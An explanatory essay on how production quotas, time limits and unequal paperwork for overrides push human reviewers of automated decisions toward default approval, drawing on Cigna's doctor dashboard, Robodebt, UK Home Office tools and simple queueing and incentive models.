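# How productivity quotas and time limits turn human review of automated decisions into default approval

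## Human review of automated decisions, and how it is measured

In human review of automated decisions, a computer system recommends what to do with a case and an employee decides whether to accept the recommendation. Insurers use this process for medical claims, social media companies for posts that software has flagged, employers for job applications, and public agencies for benefits and policing. In many of these workplaces, the employee also has a production target, such as a number of cases to close each day, which limits how closely they can examine each case before accepting the recommendation.

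In a hypothetical case, a benefits officer opens an application for a heating allowance. Her screen shows the software's recommendation, "refuse", with a one-line explanation that the income on the form does not match the tax record. She can accept the recommendation by clicking "confirm". To override it, she must fill in a form with her reasons, attach the document she relied on and name a supervisor who agrees. A clock on the screen shows how long the file has been open. Her office expects 60 decisions from her in a seven-hour day, or one every seven minutes. The mismatch may be innocent (perhaps the applicant lost a job after the tax year ended), but to find out she would have to read the attached payslips, which takes about fifteen minutes.

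She can *confirm* the recommendation, which lets it stand, or *override* it, which replaces it with a different decision. The 60 decisions are her *quota*, a required number of decisions per hour, day, month or year. Dividing her 420 working minutes by 60 gives a *time budget* of seven minutes, the average she can spend on a case and still meet the quota. *Handle time* is the time a worker spends on one case or call, though employers also use the term for the standard time they allot to it. The *backlog* is the set of cases that have arrived but are still undecided. *Default approval* means confirming the machine's output without examining the case, as the officer does if she presses "confirm" without opening the payslips. She cannot examine every file and also meet her quota, because a check takes fifteen minutes and her budget is seven.

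"Approval" here means accepting the software's recommendation, not granting the applicant's request. In the invented case, the software recommended refusing the applicant money, so default approval means the applicant gets nothing.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), looked at employers that use software to score job candidates. In a case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, the software labels each candidate red, amber or green. The hiring manager is trained to review every score, but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classes those rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. It also reports frequent evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates. A manager can therefore meaningfully review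 only some of the candidates in a queue. This harms candidates whom the software has wrongly marked down, because the manager skips the files in which a reader could have caught the error.

### Why organisations add a person

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about people that are based "solely" on automated processing. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation paper from the Dutch data protection authority, interprets this as processing without meaningful human intervention. Article 22A of the UK GDPR now similarly defines a decision as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The ICO explains the article in its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). If such a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, the organisation must tell them about it, hear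 their representations, and give them a way to contest the result and obtain human intervention.

A decision falls outside the rules on solely automated decisions if a human reviewer is meaningfully involved in it. This gives organisations a reason to put a person at the end of the process and to overstate what that person does. Most of the employers that the ICO spoke to believed that their software only supported human decisions, but the evidence the ICO saw indicated that they were using it to make solely automated ones.

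According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, the UK draft guidance says a reviewer must look at the decision while it can still change, be able to alter it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take the relevant data into account. An employer can provide the training and formal authority in advance. But taking the data into account takes minutes on every case, so a quota threatens that condition most directly.

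Organisations also add a person to catch errors. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, explains in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a reviewer who sees an output before it takes effect can still prevent the harm. In the EDPS's example, software in a benefits system should pass a case to a human when income records conflict with declared income.

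Human review is also meant to preserve accountability. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes it as US policymakers' default approach now, on the theory that someone remains answerable as long as a person looks at the output. Companies rely on the same theory in public. UnitedHealth Group's chief financial officer told reporters in July 2026 that artificial intelligence does not determine whether care is approved or denied, and Cigna and Aetna have made similar statements, according to TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*. Stacie Sutter, an executive at a company that manages billing for hospitals and doctors, told TechTarget that this is technically true. In her account, the software approves simple requests by itself and routes the others to a clinician, so it determines which requests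 a human sees.

All of this assumes that the reviewer can do the job. Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, objects in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that policymakers have not examined that assumption. The EDPS also warns that an organisation should not use the reviewer to deflect responsibility for what its system does.

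### What managers count

An automated system recommends a decision, a benefits officer makes it, and her manager sees her work as cases closed, average handling time and the size of the backlog. Case-management software can produce these figures with almost no extra work, since every click on "confirm" can leave a timestamped record. A missed error leaves no such record and comes to light only if the applicant appeals or somebody reads the file a second time. An understaffed office will be tempted to manage by the figures it already has.

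Regulators have begun to propose measures of the quality of the review itself. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, suggests tracking how many errors reviewers detect, how often they override automated decisions and how quickly they react. It also suggests giving each reviewer "a maximum workload quota for each shift", which limits the number of cases they handle, whereas a production quota sets a minimum.

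The override rate, the share of machine recommendations that reviewers replace, is probably the hardest of these measures to interpret. The EDPS holds that a system which needs frequent human correction is not ready for use, but a low override rate can mean either that the system needs little correction or that reviewers are not reading the files.

### Misplaced trust and lack of time

*Automation bias* is the tendency to give a machine's advice too much weight. A person with this bias assumes the recommendation is correct and stops looking for information that might contradict it.

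The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell significantly, even among experienced radiologists. Much of the discussion of human oversight concerns this kind of failure, in which the reviewer trusts an incorrect suggestion.

The benefits officer's difficulty is different. Suppose she distrusts the software because she has seen it misread seasonal wages. She still has only seven minutes, and checking the payslips takes fifteen. She may well confirm a refusal she half suspects is wrong, because otherwise she would fall behind. To an observer, her decision looks the same as that of a colleague who trusts the software completely.

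The two problems need different solutions. According to the EDPS, research has shown that exposing operators to a system's failures during training can reduce automation bias. This could well help the trusting colleague, but the officer already knows about the failures and needs the eight minutes she lacks.

Robodebt, the Australian government's automated debt recovery scheme, shows that performance targets can prevent proper review even when overtrust in the machine is not the main problem. Between 2016 and 2019, the scheme compared tax data with the income that welfare recipients had reported and produced debt notices where the two differed. Employees were formally responsible for validating the notices, but many processed them without proper review. The EDPS attributes this to internal policies and performance targets that rewarded the volume of notices over their accuracy. By its account,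 employees understood enough to override the notices and had the theoretical power to do so. The EDPS gives no figure for minutes per notice, so its account supports a link between targets and poor review but does not show how little time employees had. Many notices also went out with little human oversight of any kind, so quotas can explain at most part of the scheme's failure to catch errors.

In real workplaces, these causes occur together. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes an observation by Wagner and colleagues that people rubber-stamp because they lack "time, context or skills", and mentions separately that they may follow the computer to reduce their own responsibility. The causes can also reinforce each other. The EDPS cites work by Cummings on aviation, where time pressure can make automation bias worse. Spatola reports from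 his own research that people who received direct answers, in a format designed for speed, tended to rely on the system more over time, and that this reliance made them worse at noticing even obvious errors later. A reviewer who at first confirms decisions for lack of time could plausibly come to trust the machine out of habit. Even so, lack of time alone is enough to cause rubber-stamping, and an employer who treats every unexamined confirmation as an attitude problem will miss it.

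### Three claims about quotas and review

The case against production targets rests on three claims, and each could be true without the others.

Practitioners and scholars often state as a matter of course that time limits reduce checking. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls review of each decision before it takes effect the strongest but slowest form of human control, and says that it "degrades into rubber-stamping under throughput". Green has similarly observed that overseers in the cases he has studied are often "on a tight schedule" (quoted in Hindi 2025, in *Green*).

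Research on judges gives some reason for caution about the claim that time pressure turns review into default approval. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of studies of artificial intelligence in the courts, finds no sign that judges over-rely on software that scores a defendant's risk. The first field experiment with random assignment, on a sample of 1,891, produced a null result, and other work found that the influence of the recommendations shrank over time. Judges are busy, so if a heavy caseload were enough to produce default approval in every setting, these studies should have found some of it. But the review also notes, from research on automation bias, that workload affects how people respond to such aids. Comparing reviewers with tight and generous time limits on the same cases would settle the matter. If both groups caught equally many wrong recommendations, the claim would fail.

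Lack of time explains why officers leave cases unchecked, but not why they then confirm the recommendation, since a hurried officer could just as easily override every recommendation unread. The claim here is that they confirm because overriding takes more paperwork. In the invented office, confirming takes one click, while overriding requires written reasons, a document and a supervisor. Real systems can have a similar imbalance. The EDPS mentions that operators may have to explain why they reject an output.

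Pressure to approve automated decisions can come from more than paperwork. From 2014 to 2019, an algorithm in Poland's employment service sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers had the authority to change the category, but they had excessive workloads and no clear guidelines on when to intervene, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes for fear of scrutiny from above. The claim about paperwork can be tested. If it is right, reviewers who must give reasons for confirming a decision but not for overriding it should override more of the cases they haven't checked. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends a milder requirement, that reviewers document their reasons whether they agree or disagree.

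The remaining claim is that outsiders can detect default approval from operating data, without observing the reviewers. Journalists have inferred it from the time spent per case, most famously an average of 1.2 seconds at the insurer Cigna. Auditors have instead measured how often reviewers agree with the system. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. The EDPS comments that such a figure may reflect trust in the tool but also raises doubts about independent judgment. An auditor cannot tell from the percentage alone which of at least three explanations applies, namely that the system is nearly always right, that the officers trust it too much, or that they have no time to disagree.

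Regulators have nevertheless started to attach consequences to this sort of evidence. In 2019 the ICO took the view that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they assessed its outputs, according to a summary on the law blog Data Protection Report (2019). *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) reports that Colorado's attorney general adopted rules on 19 November 2026 that move the burden of proof in hiring. Under these rules, a score or ranking that an employer reviews before or during a hiring decision is presumed to have materially influenced it. Staney, who writes a newsletter on recruitment, concludes that to rebut the presumption, an employer will need evidence of what else the recruiter looked at, how much time they had, and whether they had the authority to disagree.

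## How a production target becomes a limit on each case

The benefits officer's quota of 60 decisions a day fixed her time budget at seven minutes, without her manager ever having to mention minutes. For a whole office the calculation is:

time budget = (reviewers × working seconds per reviewer) ÷ cases

Suppose an office has 20 reviewers, each with six hours a day for casework after meetings and breaks. Together they have 7,200 minutes of reviewing time a day. If 1,440 cases arrive each day, reviewers can spend an average of five minutes on each. Then the agency extends its software to a second benefit, the number of cases doubles to 2,880, and the office hires nobody. The average falls to two and a half minutes, although no one at the agency has judged that this is enough time to check a case.

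The time left for checking falls by more than half. If opening a file, reading the recommendation and recording a decision take 90 seconds, the reviewer now has 60 seconds to examine the evidence instead of 210.

Since the budget is an average, reviewers can save time on simple cases and spend it on difficult ones. If four fifths of cases take only a minute each, the original budget leaves 21 minutes for each of the others, and the reduced budget leaves eight and a half. But a reviewer has to decide which cases are simple before she has read them, often from little more than the software's summary. A wrong recommendation that looks routine will get only a minute of review under either budget.

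Something similar happened at a mid-sized software company that *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers rose to 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that received a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment.

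The target applied to finished code, not to reviews, so reviewers lost time per case without anyone setting them a quota. An approval without comment doesn't prove default approval, however, because a reviewer may read a change carefully and find nothing to say. Engineers later reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality, though they caution that their measures miss many defects. The company also moved much of the checking to software. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

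### Why managers shorten handle times

An office can keep its time per case the same and let the backlog grow. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, explains why few managers can do this for long.

With a time budget of 300 seconds per case, the 20 reviewers can decide 1,440 cases a day. If 1,500 arrive each day, the backlog grows by 60 cases a day. After 250 working days it reaches 15,000 cases, more than ten days' work for the whole office, and it keeps growing as long as arrivals exceed capacity.

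Long waits begin before that point. The table gives the average wait before a reviewer opens a case. It uses the simplest standard model, which assumes one reviewer, cases that arrive at random, and decisions that take five minutes on average but vary widely.

| Share of the reviewer's time that cases take up | Average wait in working time |
|---|---|
| 80% | 20 minutes |
| 90% | 45 minutes |
| 95% | 1 hour 35 minutes |
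| 99% | 8 hours 15 minutes |

If *u* is the share of a reviewer's time in use, the average wait is *u* ÷ (1 − *u*) times the average decision time, so it rises steeply as *u* approaches 1. This happens because a reviewer can't decide cases before they arrive. Spare time on a quiet morning is lost, while a busy morning leaves a queue that only later spare time can clear. Several reviewers who share one queue have shorter waits at the same load, but their waits also climb steeply near capacity.

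A busy office therefore takes a long time to recover from a small surge in cases. At 95% of capacity, the 20 reviewers receive 1,368 cases a day and can handle 72 more. If 720 extra cases arrive at once, perhaps after a rule change, the office needs ten working days to clear them, compared with two and a half at 80% of capacity.

The manager of such an office can hire, but recruitment and training take months and need budget approval. She can offer overtime for a while. A public agency usually can't turn applicants away, and an insurer may face legal deadlines to respond. Cutting the handle time costs no money and works the same day. In the office that receives 1,500 cases, a cut from 300 seconds to 285 raises capacity to 1,515, and the backlog stops growing. The manager sees the improvement in her weekly figures, which don't count wrong decisions.

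A cut that began as an emergency measure can become permanent. Oliva and Sterman (2001), in *Cutting Corners and Working Overtime*, studied a consumer lending centre at a large UK bank and built a simulation model of it from interviews, observation and the centre's records. They found that temporary increases in demand permanently eroded service standards, through the centre's rules for capacity and overtime and through the quality that staff aimed for. The same could happen in the invented office if a manager plans next year's staffing from this year's average of 285 seconds and concludes that she has enough people. The study modelled one bank's lending operation, where no software recommended decisions, so it supports the mechanism but doesn't show how common it is in the review of automated decisions.

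### How Cigna scored its medical directors

The best-documented example of such a target comes from the US health insurer Cigna. Its medical directors are doctors who review the cases that nurses have marked for denial or are unsure about, and decide whether the company will pay for treatment. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024), reported for the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, tells the story of Debby Day, who held this job from 2005 until 2022. In her account, nurses made the recommendations, so the case is evidence about quotas and review more than about machines. It is also separate from the Cigna program for denying claims in batches, which produced the 1.2-second average.

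Each month Cigna sent more than 70 of its doctors a spreadsheet that let them compare their case counts with their colleagues'. One of Day's managers called it the "productivity dashboard" in a written evaluation. The reporters obtained the January and February 2022 editions, which listed a handle time of four minutes for a prior authorization, a request to approve treatment in advance. The handle time was two to five minutes for most drug requests and four and a half for a decision about hospital discharge.

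The dashboard also gave each doctor a percentage. Cigna wouldn't explain how it calculated this figure, so the reporters looked for a formula that would reproduce it. They multiplied the number of cases of each type by the time Cigna allotted to that type, added up the results and divided the total by the hours the doctor had worked:

score = sum of (cases × allotted time) ÷ hours worked

The formula matched 87% of the doctors' scores exactly, and all but one of the rest to within one or two percentage points. Cigna said that the reporters' copy of the dashboard was inaccurate and that the formula might be too, but it didn't identify an error in either. A wrong formula would be unlikely to match so many scores by chance.

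With invented case counts, the calculation runs as follows. A doctor works 120 hours in a month, or 7,200 minutes.

| Type of case | Cases | Allotted minutes | Credit in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior authorization | 800 | 4 | 3,200 |
| Drug request | 400 | 3 | 1,200 |
| Hospital discharge | 80 | 4.5 | 360 |
| Total | 1,280 | | 4,760 |

Her score is 4,760 ÷ 7,200, or 66%. To reach 70% in the same hours, she needs another 280 minutes of credit, which means 70 more prior authorizations. She gets four minutes of credit for each one, whether she decides it at a glance or spends 25 minutes on it because the file contains a mistake, and whether her decision is right or wrong.

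Day's work was slow in this way. She told Rucker and Armstrong that she read medical studies and patients' records before she agreed to a denial, and that she found errors in the nurses' files. In one file, a nurse had recommended refusing a neck ultrasound as unnecessary, when the patient's injury was to the hip. Some colleagues kept up by pasting in denial language the nurses had prepared. Day and another former medical director said people at Cigna called this "click and close".

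In October 2020 Cigna put Day on a performance improvement plan that required her to raise her score to at least 70%, slightly below the median for medical directors, or risk dismissal. She appealed to the human resources department that December. An employee there replied that her supervisor appreciated her attention to detail but had metrics "that he must hold everyone to". In a call that Day recorded, the supervisor told her that nobody was asking her not to do quality work, and that "we need to get your productivity up". She refused to change her method and took leave for depression. A third of her colleagues had lower scores than she did in January 2022, and a quarter did in February. She retired that spring.

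Cigna says the handle times were averages of how long its doctors took, while Day and others say they understood them as maximums. The 70% threshold was looser than a strict four-minute limit, because a doctor who handled only prior authorizations and had no other duties could spend about 5.7 minutes on each and still reach it. If meetings and training took up 30% of her hours, she would be back to four minutes. Even an average becomes a standard once a doctor can lose her job for falling too far behind it. That standard can also tighten by itself if a company recalculates its averages from recent work, because doctors who speed up to improve their scores lower the averages they will be measured against next.

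The company also says it used the dashboard mainly to check that it had enough medical directors for the work. The reconstructed formula would suit that purpose. Multiplying cases by average times and adding the results across all the doctors shows what fraction of their available working time the caseload requires. For a single doctor, however, the same fraction depends on how fast she works. Cigna first said that it did not use the dashboard to evaluate medical directors, and later said that managers might use it as "one data point" when a doctor's figures were far from those of her peers. Day's improvement plan went further by making a particular score a condition of keeping her job.

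Cigna said it was false that compensation was tied to denials or handle time. But in February 2019 Day's boss had written to her that transaction volume, a dashboard metric similar to the later score, was among the factors "we use to determine merit raises, bonus" and stock awards. Both statements could be literally true, because transaction volume doesn't measure the minutes spent on a case. The difference is slight for a doctor with fixed hours, because she can raise her volume by deciding cases faster or by cutting other duties. Day's boss also wrote in the email that the allotments were meant to allow for more complicated cases.

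Cigna describes Day as a disgruntled former employee whose views do not represent those of its doctors, and says it expects thorough and independent reviews. Two other former medical directors, whom the reporters found independently of her, also took the dashboard as a sign that the company valued speed. The documents show that Cigna scored doctors on output and threatened at least one over her score. They don't show how many patients lost coverage as a result. Finding that out would require comparing the error rates of fast and slow reviewers.

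### Why speed crowds out accuracy

When Day objected to the counting in 2019, she told her boss that newer doctors were all asking, "how is quality measured?" She also asked how often patients won appeals against medical directors' decisions, and said nobody would tell her.

A reviewer must divide limited attention between closing cases and getting them right. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled jobs like this, in which an employer can measure one part of the work well and another part badly or not at all.

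In the version of their model that best fits reviewing, effort is equally tiring for the worker whichever task she spends it on. She doesn't mind working up to a certain amount, even for a fixed wage. Within that amount she doesn't care how she divides her effort, so she follows the employer's wishes and gives some to each task. If the employer adds a bonus for each closed case, every minute she moves from checking to closing earns her more money and is no more tiring, so she stops checking altogether and closes more cases.

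The case for rewarding one task weakens as the other tasks competing for the same attention become harder to measure. In a more general version of this argument, two tasks compete only partly. *B*₁ is the employer's gain from a little more effort on the measured task, *B*₂ is the gain from a little more effort on the unmeasured one, and *k* is how strongly the first task draws effort away from the second. If *B*₁ is smaller than *k* × *B*₂, the best reward for the measured task is below zero, even though the employer wants that task done. If speed is measured, care is not, and *k* is one half, the best reward for speed falls below zero once extra care is worth more than twice as much as extra speed.

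Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that a fixed wage is best when the measured part of a job is worthless without the unmeasured part. They use this to explain why home renovation contracts seldom reward builders for finishing on time, although delays are common and a completion date is easy to check. The homeowner can't easily measure care and attention to detail, and a bonus for speed would lead the builder to neglect them. Commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality better, and their contracts often do reward timely completion.

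Human review appears to meet this condition when its purpose is to catch errors, because a reviewer who examines nothing makes no decision more accurate, however many she closes. But an organisation that wants a person in the process mainly for legal cover benefits even from confirmations made without examination. That employer can sensibly set a speed target, though doing so disadvantages the people whose cases it decides.

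The prediction that checking falls to zero is too extreme for real workplaces. Day kept checking under threat of dismissal, and professional conscience presumably keeps many others checking to some degree. Checking can also suffer without a bonus for speed, as the software company's reviewers found when their load doubled. When time is short, a speed target makes the problem worse by penalising a reviewer who responds by working more slowly than her colleagues.

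According to the model, an employer can encourage care by rewarding it directly or by removing the reward for whatever competes with it. The first approach requires a usable measure of quality, such as the appeal results Day asked for. Rucker and Armstrong report that the pharmacy chain Walgreens took the second approach in 2022, when it dropped speed measures from pharmacists' performance reviews after complaints that these measures could lead to dangerous mistakes.

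## Why disagreeing costs more than agreeing

A speed target rewards whichever decision takes less time. In the invented benefits office, confirming is faster because an override requires written reasons, a document and a supervisor's agreement. A *justification cost* is extra work that one choice requires and the other doesn't. The UK Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, uses software with a documented justification cost.

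### The Home Office's IPIC tool

Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) suggests which immigration action staff should consider next, and for which person. The Home Office explained how it works in evidence quoted in the ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024). "Business rules" pick out records that meet certain conditions, managers narrow the results to suit their priorities, and the software lists the remaining cases in order. A member of staff then accepts (confirms) or rejects (overrides) each recommendation.

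The campaign group Privacy International spent a year requesting documents about the tool. According to its *Automating the hostile environment* (October 2024), officials must give an explanation if they reject a recommendation but not if they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

Privacy International argues that requiring an explanation for rejections and allowing more time to change them both push officials towards accepting. The explanation clearly does, since only officials who reject have to write one. The effect of the longer window is harder to judge. It could reassure an unsure official that she can reject now and reconsider later. But officials then have less time to correct a mistaken acceptance in the tool than a mistaken rejection, even though a mistaken acceptance is worse for the person facing enforcement.

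The Home Office and Privacy International disagree about which decisions IPIC influences. The Home Office says IPIC only recommends which cases a caseworker should take up next. It says the tool doesn't recommend whether to grant an application or bail, and that staff don't use it for decisions to impose removal directions or bail conditions. Privacy International replies that the training materials mention recommendations about bail conditions, deportations and the EU Settlement Scheme, under which EU citizens apply to stay in the UK after Brexit.

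The Home Office says that a member of staff considers every recommendation, that it encourages staff to reject those they think inappropriate, and that it sets no targets for how many they accept or reject. An office without such targets can still have a quota for how many recommendations staff get through. An official who rejects many of them then falls behind because she has to explain her rejections, even though nobody has told her to accept. Privacy International refers to "punishing targets and casework backlogs" but gives no figures. It also asks what would stop officials from rubber-stamping recommendations, without showing that they do. The evidence on IPIC therefore establishes that rejecting a recommendation takes extra work to justify, but not how little time officials have or how often they accept one unread.

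The Home Office also says that accepting a recommendation in IPIC doesn't carry it out, because staff must still enter the action in the core casework systems. This could weaken the complaint about unequal work. If the same official makes that entry and it takes longer than explaining a rejection, rejecting may be quicker overall. The comparison depends on who makes the entry and when managers count a case as finished. An official still saves time by accepting if her count goes up when she clicks "accept" and a colleague makes the entry. The entry could also serve as another check on the case if the person making it does more than copy the recommendation.

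### GPS tags and the complaint to the regulator

The Home Office uses a related program, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool (EMRT), for people who must wear a GPS ankle tag as a condition of immigration bail. Staff review each person's tagging every quarter. The tool recommends either keeping the ankle tag or switching to a device that isn't attached to the body but requires the person to submit biometric information several times a day. It also calculates a "harm score" that sets the minimum time the person must wear the ankle tag.

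Reviewers can only accept or reject the EMRT's recommendation, according to Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government*. The group found no meaningful human intervention in the harm score, so whether a reviewer can change the score matters more there than her paperwork. Home Office figures reported in Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* show that the tool was used for more than 1,700 reviews over 80 days in 2023. That is about 21 a day, but calculating the minutes per review would require knowing how many people did the work.

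On 18 August 2025 Privacy International complained to the Information Commissioner about both tools. The group argues that the unequal requirements in IPIC discourage proper scrutiny and so breach the principle that organisations must process personal data fairly. It also argues that some of the decisions may be solely automated. It wants an enforcement notice that stops the Home Office from processing data with either tool, or at least makes it comply with the law.

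Computer Weekly reported that the ICO was investigating. Privacy International's page on the case, *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, listed no outcome as of May 2026. An earlier complaint from the group, about GPS tagging, had led the ICO to issue a formal warning.

The ICO had already considered IPIC in November 2024 and accepted the Home Office's explanation that it was not an automated decision-making tool. It relied partly on user guides that told staff they could reject recommendations. But this was a freedom of information case about whether publishing the rest of the documents would help people evade immigration controls. The ICO ruled that the Home Office could withhold them, and did not assess whether officials had enough time or reason to disagree with the software.

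### How paperwork reduces checking

A small model can show how the extra work of justifying a disagreement combines with a time limit. Its numbers are illustrative and don't come from the Home Office or any other organisation.

Suppose a reviewer takes *a* seconds to confirm a case, *s* seconds to inspect it and *r* seconds to override it. She overrides a share *p* of the cases she inspects and confirms the rest. Her time budget is *b* seconds per case.

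A case she doesn't inspect takes her *a* seconds. One she does inspect takes *s* seconds for the inspection, followed by *a* seconds if she confirms or *r* if she overrides. On average, each inspection therefore adds *s* + *p*(*r* − *a*) seconds to the basic cost of a confirmation. She has *b* − *a* seconds per case to spare for this, so:

share of cases she can inspect = (*b* − *a*) ÷ (*s* + *p*(*r* − *a*))

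The share can't exceed one. If the formula gives a larger number, she has time to inspect everything.

Suppose a reviewer has an average of 120 seconds per case. Confirming a decision takes 10 seconds, inspecting a case takes 120, and overriding a decision takes 600. She overrides a tenth of the cases she inspects. After the 10 seconds for confirming, she has 110 seconds to spare per case. Each inspection adds 179 seconds on average, including the extra time for overrides, so she can inspect about 61% of cases. If overriding also took 10 seconds, each inspection would add 120 seconds and she could inspect about 92%.

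The difference matters more for the errors she misses. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and she can't tell which ones until she inspects them, but always recognises a wrong one when she does. She misses about 39 of the 100 with the long form and about 8 with the short one.

The table shows what happens when the software gets worse, so that she has to override three in ten of the cases she inspects.

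| Time to override | Share inspected if she overrides 10% | Share inspected if she overrides 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 600 seconds | 61% | 37% |
| 40 seconds | 89% | 85% |
| 10 seconds | 92% | 92% |

When an override takes ten minutes, a reviewer inspects fewer cases as the software makes more mistakes, because each mistake she finds takes time she needed for other files. Human review is therefore least thorough when the software is least accurate. When an override takes no longer than a confirmation, the software's error rate doesn't affect how many cases she can inspect.

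The model also explains why a hurried reviewer confirms unread cases instead of overriding them. Overriding a case unread takes her 600 seconds, five times her time budget, while confirming it takes 10. If both took 10 seconds, she would still have to decide about 8% of cases unread, but confirming them would save no time.

However, a shorter override form can't make up for a very tight quota. A reviewer who has 60 seconds per case and can override in 10 seconds inspects about 42% of cases, fewer than the 61% she inspects when she has 120 seconds per case and the form takes ten minutes.

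The formula assumes that she always overrides a recommendation she finds wrong, which probably makes the result too optimistic. Once she has read the file, an override takes her 590 seconds longer than a confirmation, enough time to inspect almost five other cases. If she is behind on her quota, she may let the recommendation stand, especially if the file leaves some room for doubt. If she did this every time, she would inspect 92% of cases and correct none, but an employer who measured only how many files she opened would think she was doing well.

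### Whether approving or denying is quicker in insurance

Cigna and Debby Day, one of its former doctors, disagree about whether it is faster to approve or deny a request. Day told reporters that doctors met their numbers by denying requests. Cigna replied that this made no sense, because "it would be far quicker to approve all claims". It told Rucker and Armstrong that a denial requires a letter and a deeper review of clinical data, and may require further review by a senior clinical director and a call to the patient's doctor.

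Another former Cigna medical director, who spoke anonymously, said denying was far quicker than approving because a doctor with too much work could accept the nurse's prepared denial. Cigna said it was unaware that anyone called this "click and close" and would not tolerate the behaviour. It also said it did not allow its doctors to rubber-stamp a nurse's recommendation.

Both accounts could be accurate, because they describe different parts of the process. Cigna's nurses could approve payment themselves, which is the quickest outcome for the company because no doctor sees the request. When a nurse had recommended denial and written the text, much of the work that Cigna lists was already done, or at least looked done, by the time the request reached a medical director.

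To approve such a request responsibly, the doctor had to check whether the nurse was wrong. Day described the file of a newborn who needed an epilepsy evaluation, in which the nurse had listed the mother as the patient. Day corrected the error and believed the request would certainly have been denied otherwise. The correction may have been quick, but she had to read the file closely to find the mistake.

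The former medical director's account doesn't explain why a doctor who only wanted to save time would deny requests rather than approve them unread, which would have required no denial letter. Denial would have been quicker only if approving a request against the nurse's advice required an explanation or other extra work. Neither side told the reporters what a doctor had to write to approve a request that a nurse had marked for denial. Cigna could settle this by using its own records to compare how long doctors spent on approvals and denials of requests that nurses had recommended denying. The handle times on its dashboard can't settle it because they were set by type of request, not by outcome.

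The dispute still points to a general rule that the easiest decision is the one whose paperwork already exists, whether it helps or harms the applicant. A denial takes a doctor less work when a nurse has already drafted it. A patent examiner has to justify a rejection in writing, so granting the patent takes less work. Predicting which way a hurried reviewer will lean therefore requires knowing what is already on the screen when she opens the case.

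Software can easily make disagreeing more work than agreeing. A program that recommends refusing a benefit can instantly draft a refusal letter to match. A reviewer who agrees can send that draft, but one who disagrees has to write a letter granting the benefit herself.

### Supervisors, blame and audits

Writing reasons for an override takes only the reviewer's time, but getting a supervisor's consent also takes time that the whole office shares. Suppose an office has 20 reviewers who each work through cases for six hours a day and are allowed 120 seconds per case. Together they decide 3,600 cases a day. If they inspect 61% of them and override a tenth of those, they send their supervisor about 220 overrides a day. A supervisor who needs three minutes for each can handle 120 in six hours. The rest wait until the next day, when another 220 arrive. Reviewers will soon learn to send only the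 overrides they feel most strongly about, and the supervisor may start to approve those without reading them.

Disagreeing can also expose the reviewer to a superior's disapproval. A Polish employment adviser whose manager discouraged changes to a job seeker's category risked trouble by making one, even if it took only a moment to enter.

A reviewer also faces more blame for overriding a correct recommendation than for accepting a wrong one. If she accepts a wrong one, she can say that she followed the system, and her colleagues would probably have done the same, but she alone is responsible for a mistaken override. If a caseworker rejects a recommendation to act against someone who later commits a serious crime, her name is on the rejection, next to her explanation. A caseworker who wrongly accepts a recommendation may never hear about the case again. Even with unlimited time, a cautious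 employee could reasonably override only when she is nearly certain.

An employer increases this difference if it audits only overrides. Suppose auditors check one override in five and no confirmations. A reviewer overrides 100 recommendations, 10 of them wrongly, and confirms 1,000, 50 of them wrongly. She can expect two criticisms, both for overriding, although 50 of her 60 mistakes were confirmations. She can avoid all criticism by never overriding again. The auditors can't learn how many wrong recommendations reach the public, because they don't check confirmations.

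Some managers have a practical reason to audit this way. An auditor can check overrides quickly because they are few and come with written reasons. Confirmations are numerous and may have no notes, so checking one means redoing the review. A random sample of all decisions avoids the bias but takes longer per file. The Home Office said, in a reply to the freedom of information request quoted by the ICO, that it checks IPIC's data and business rules every year using a random sample. That could reveal faulty rules, but the Home Office didn't mention checking whether individual officials were right to accept or reject IPIC's recommendations.

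### The case for asking only overriders for reasons

There are good arguments for requiring reviewers to give reasons when they override the software but not when they confirm its decision. When the software is usually right, overrides are unusual, and the people who maintain it can learn from the explanations where it fails. An office that required a written explanation for every routine confirmation would have less time for difficult files. Written reasons can also restrain an official who favours some applicants, dislikes others or acts on a hunch.

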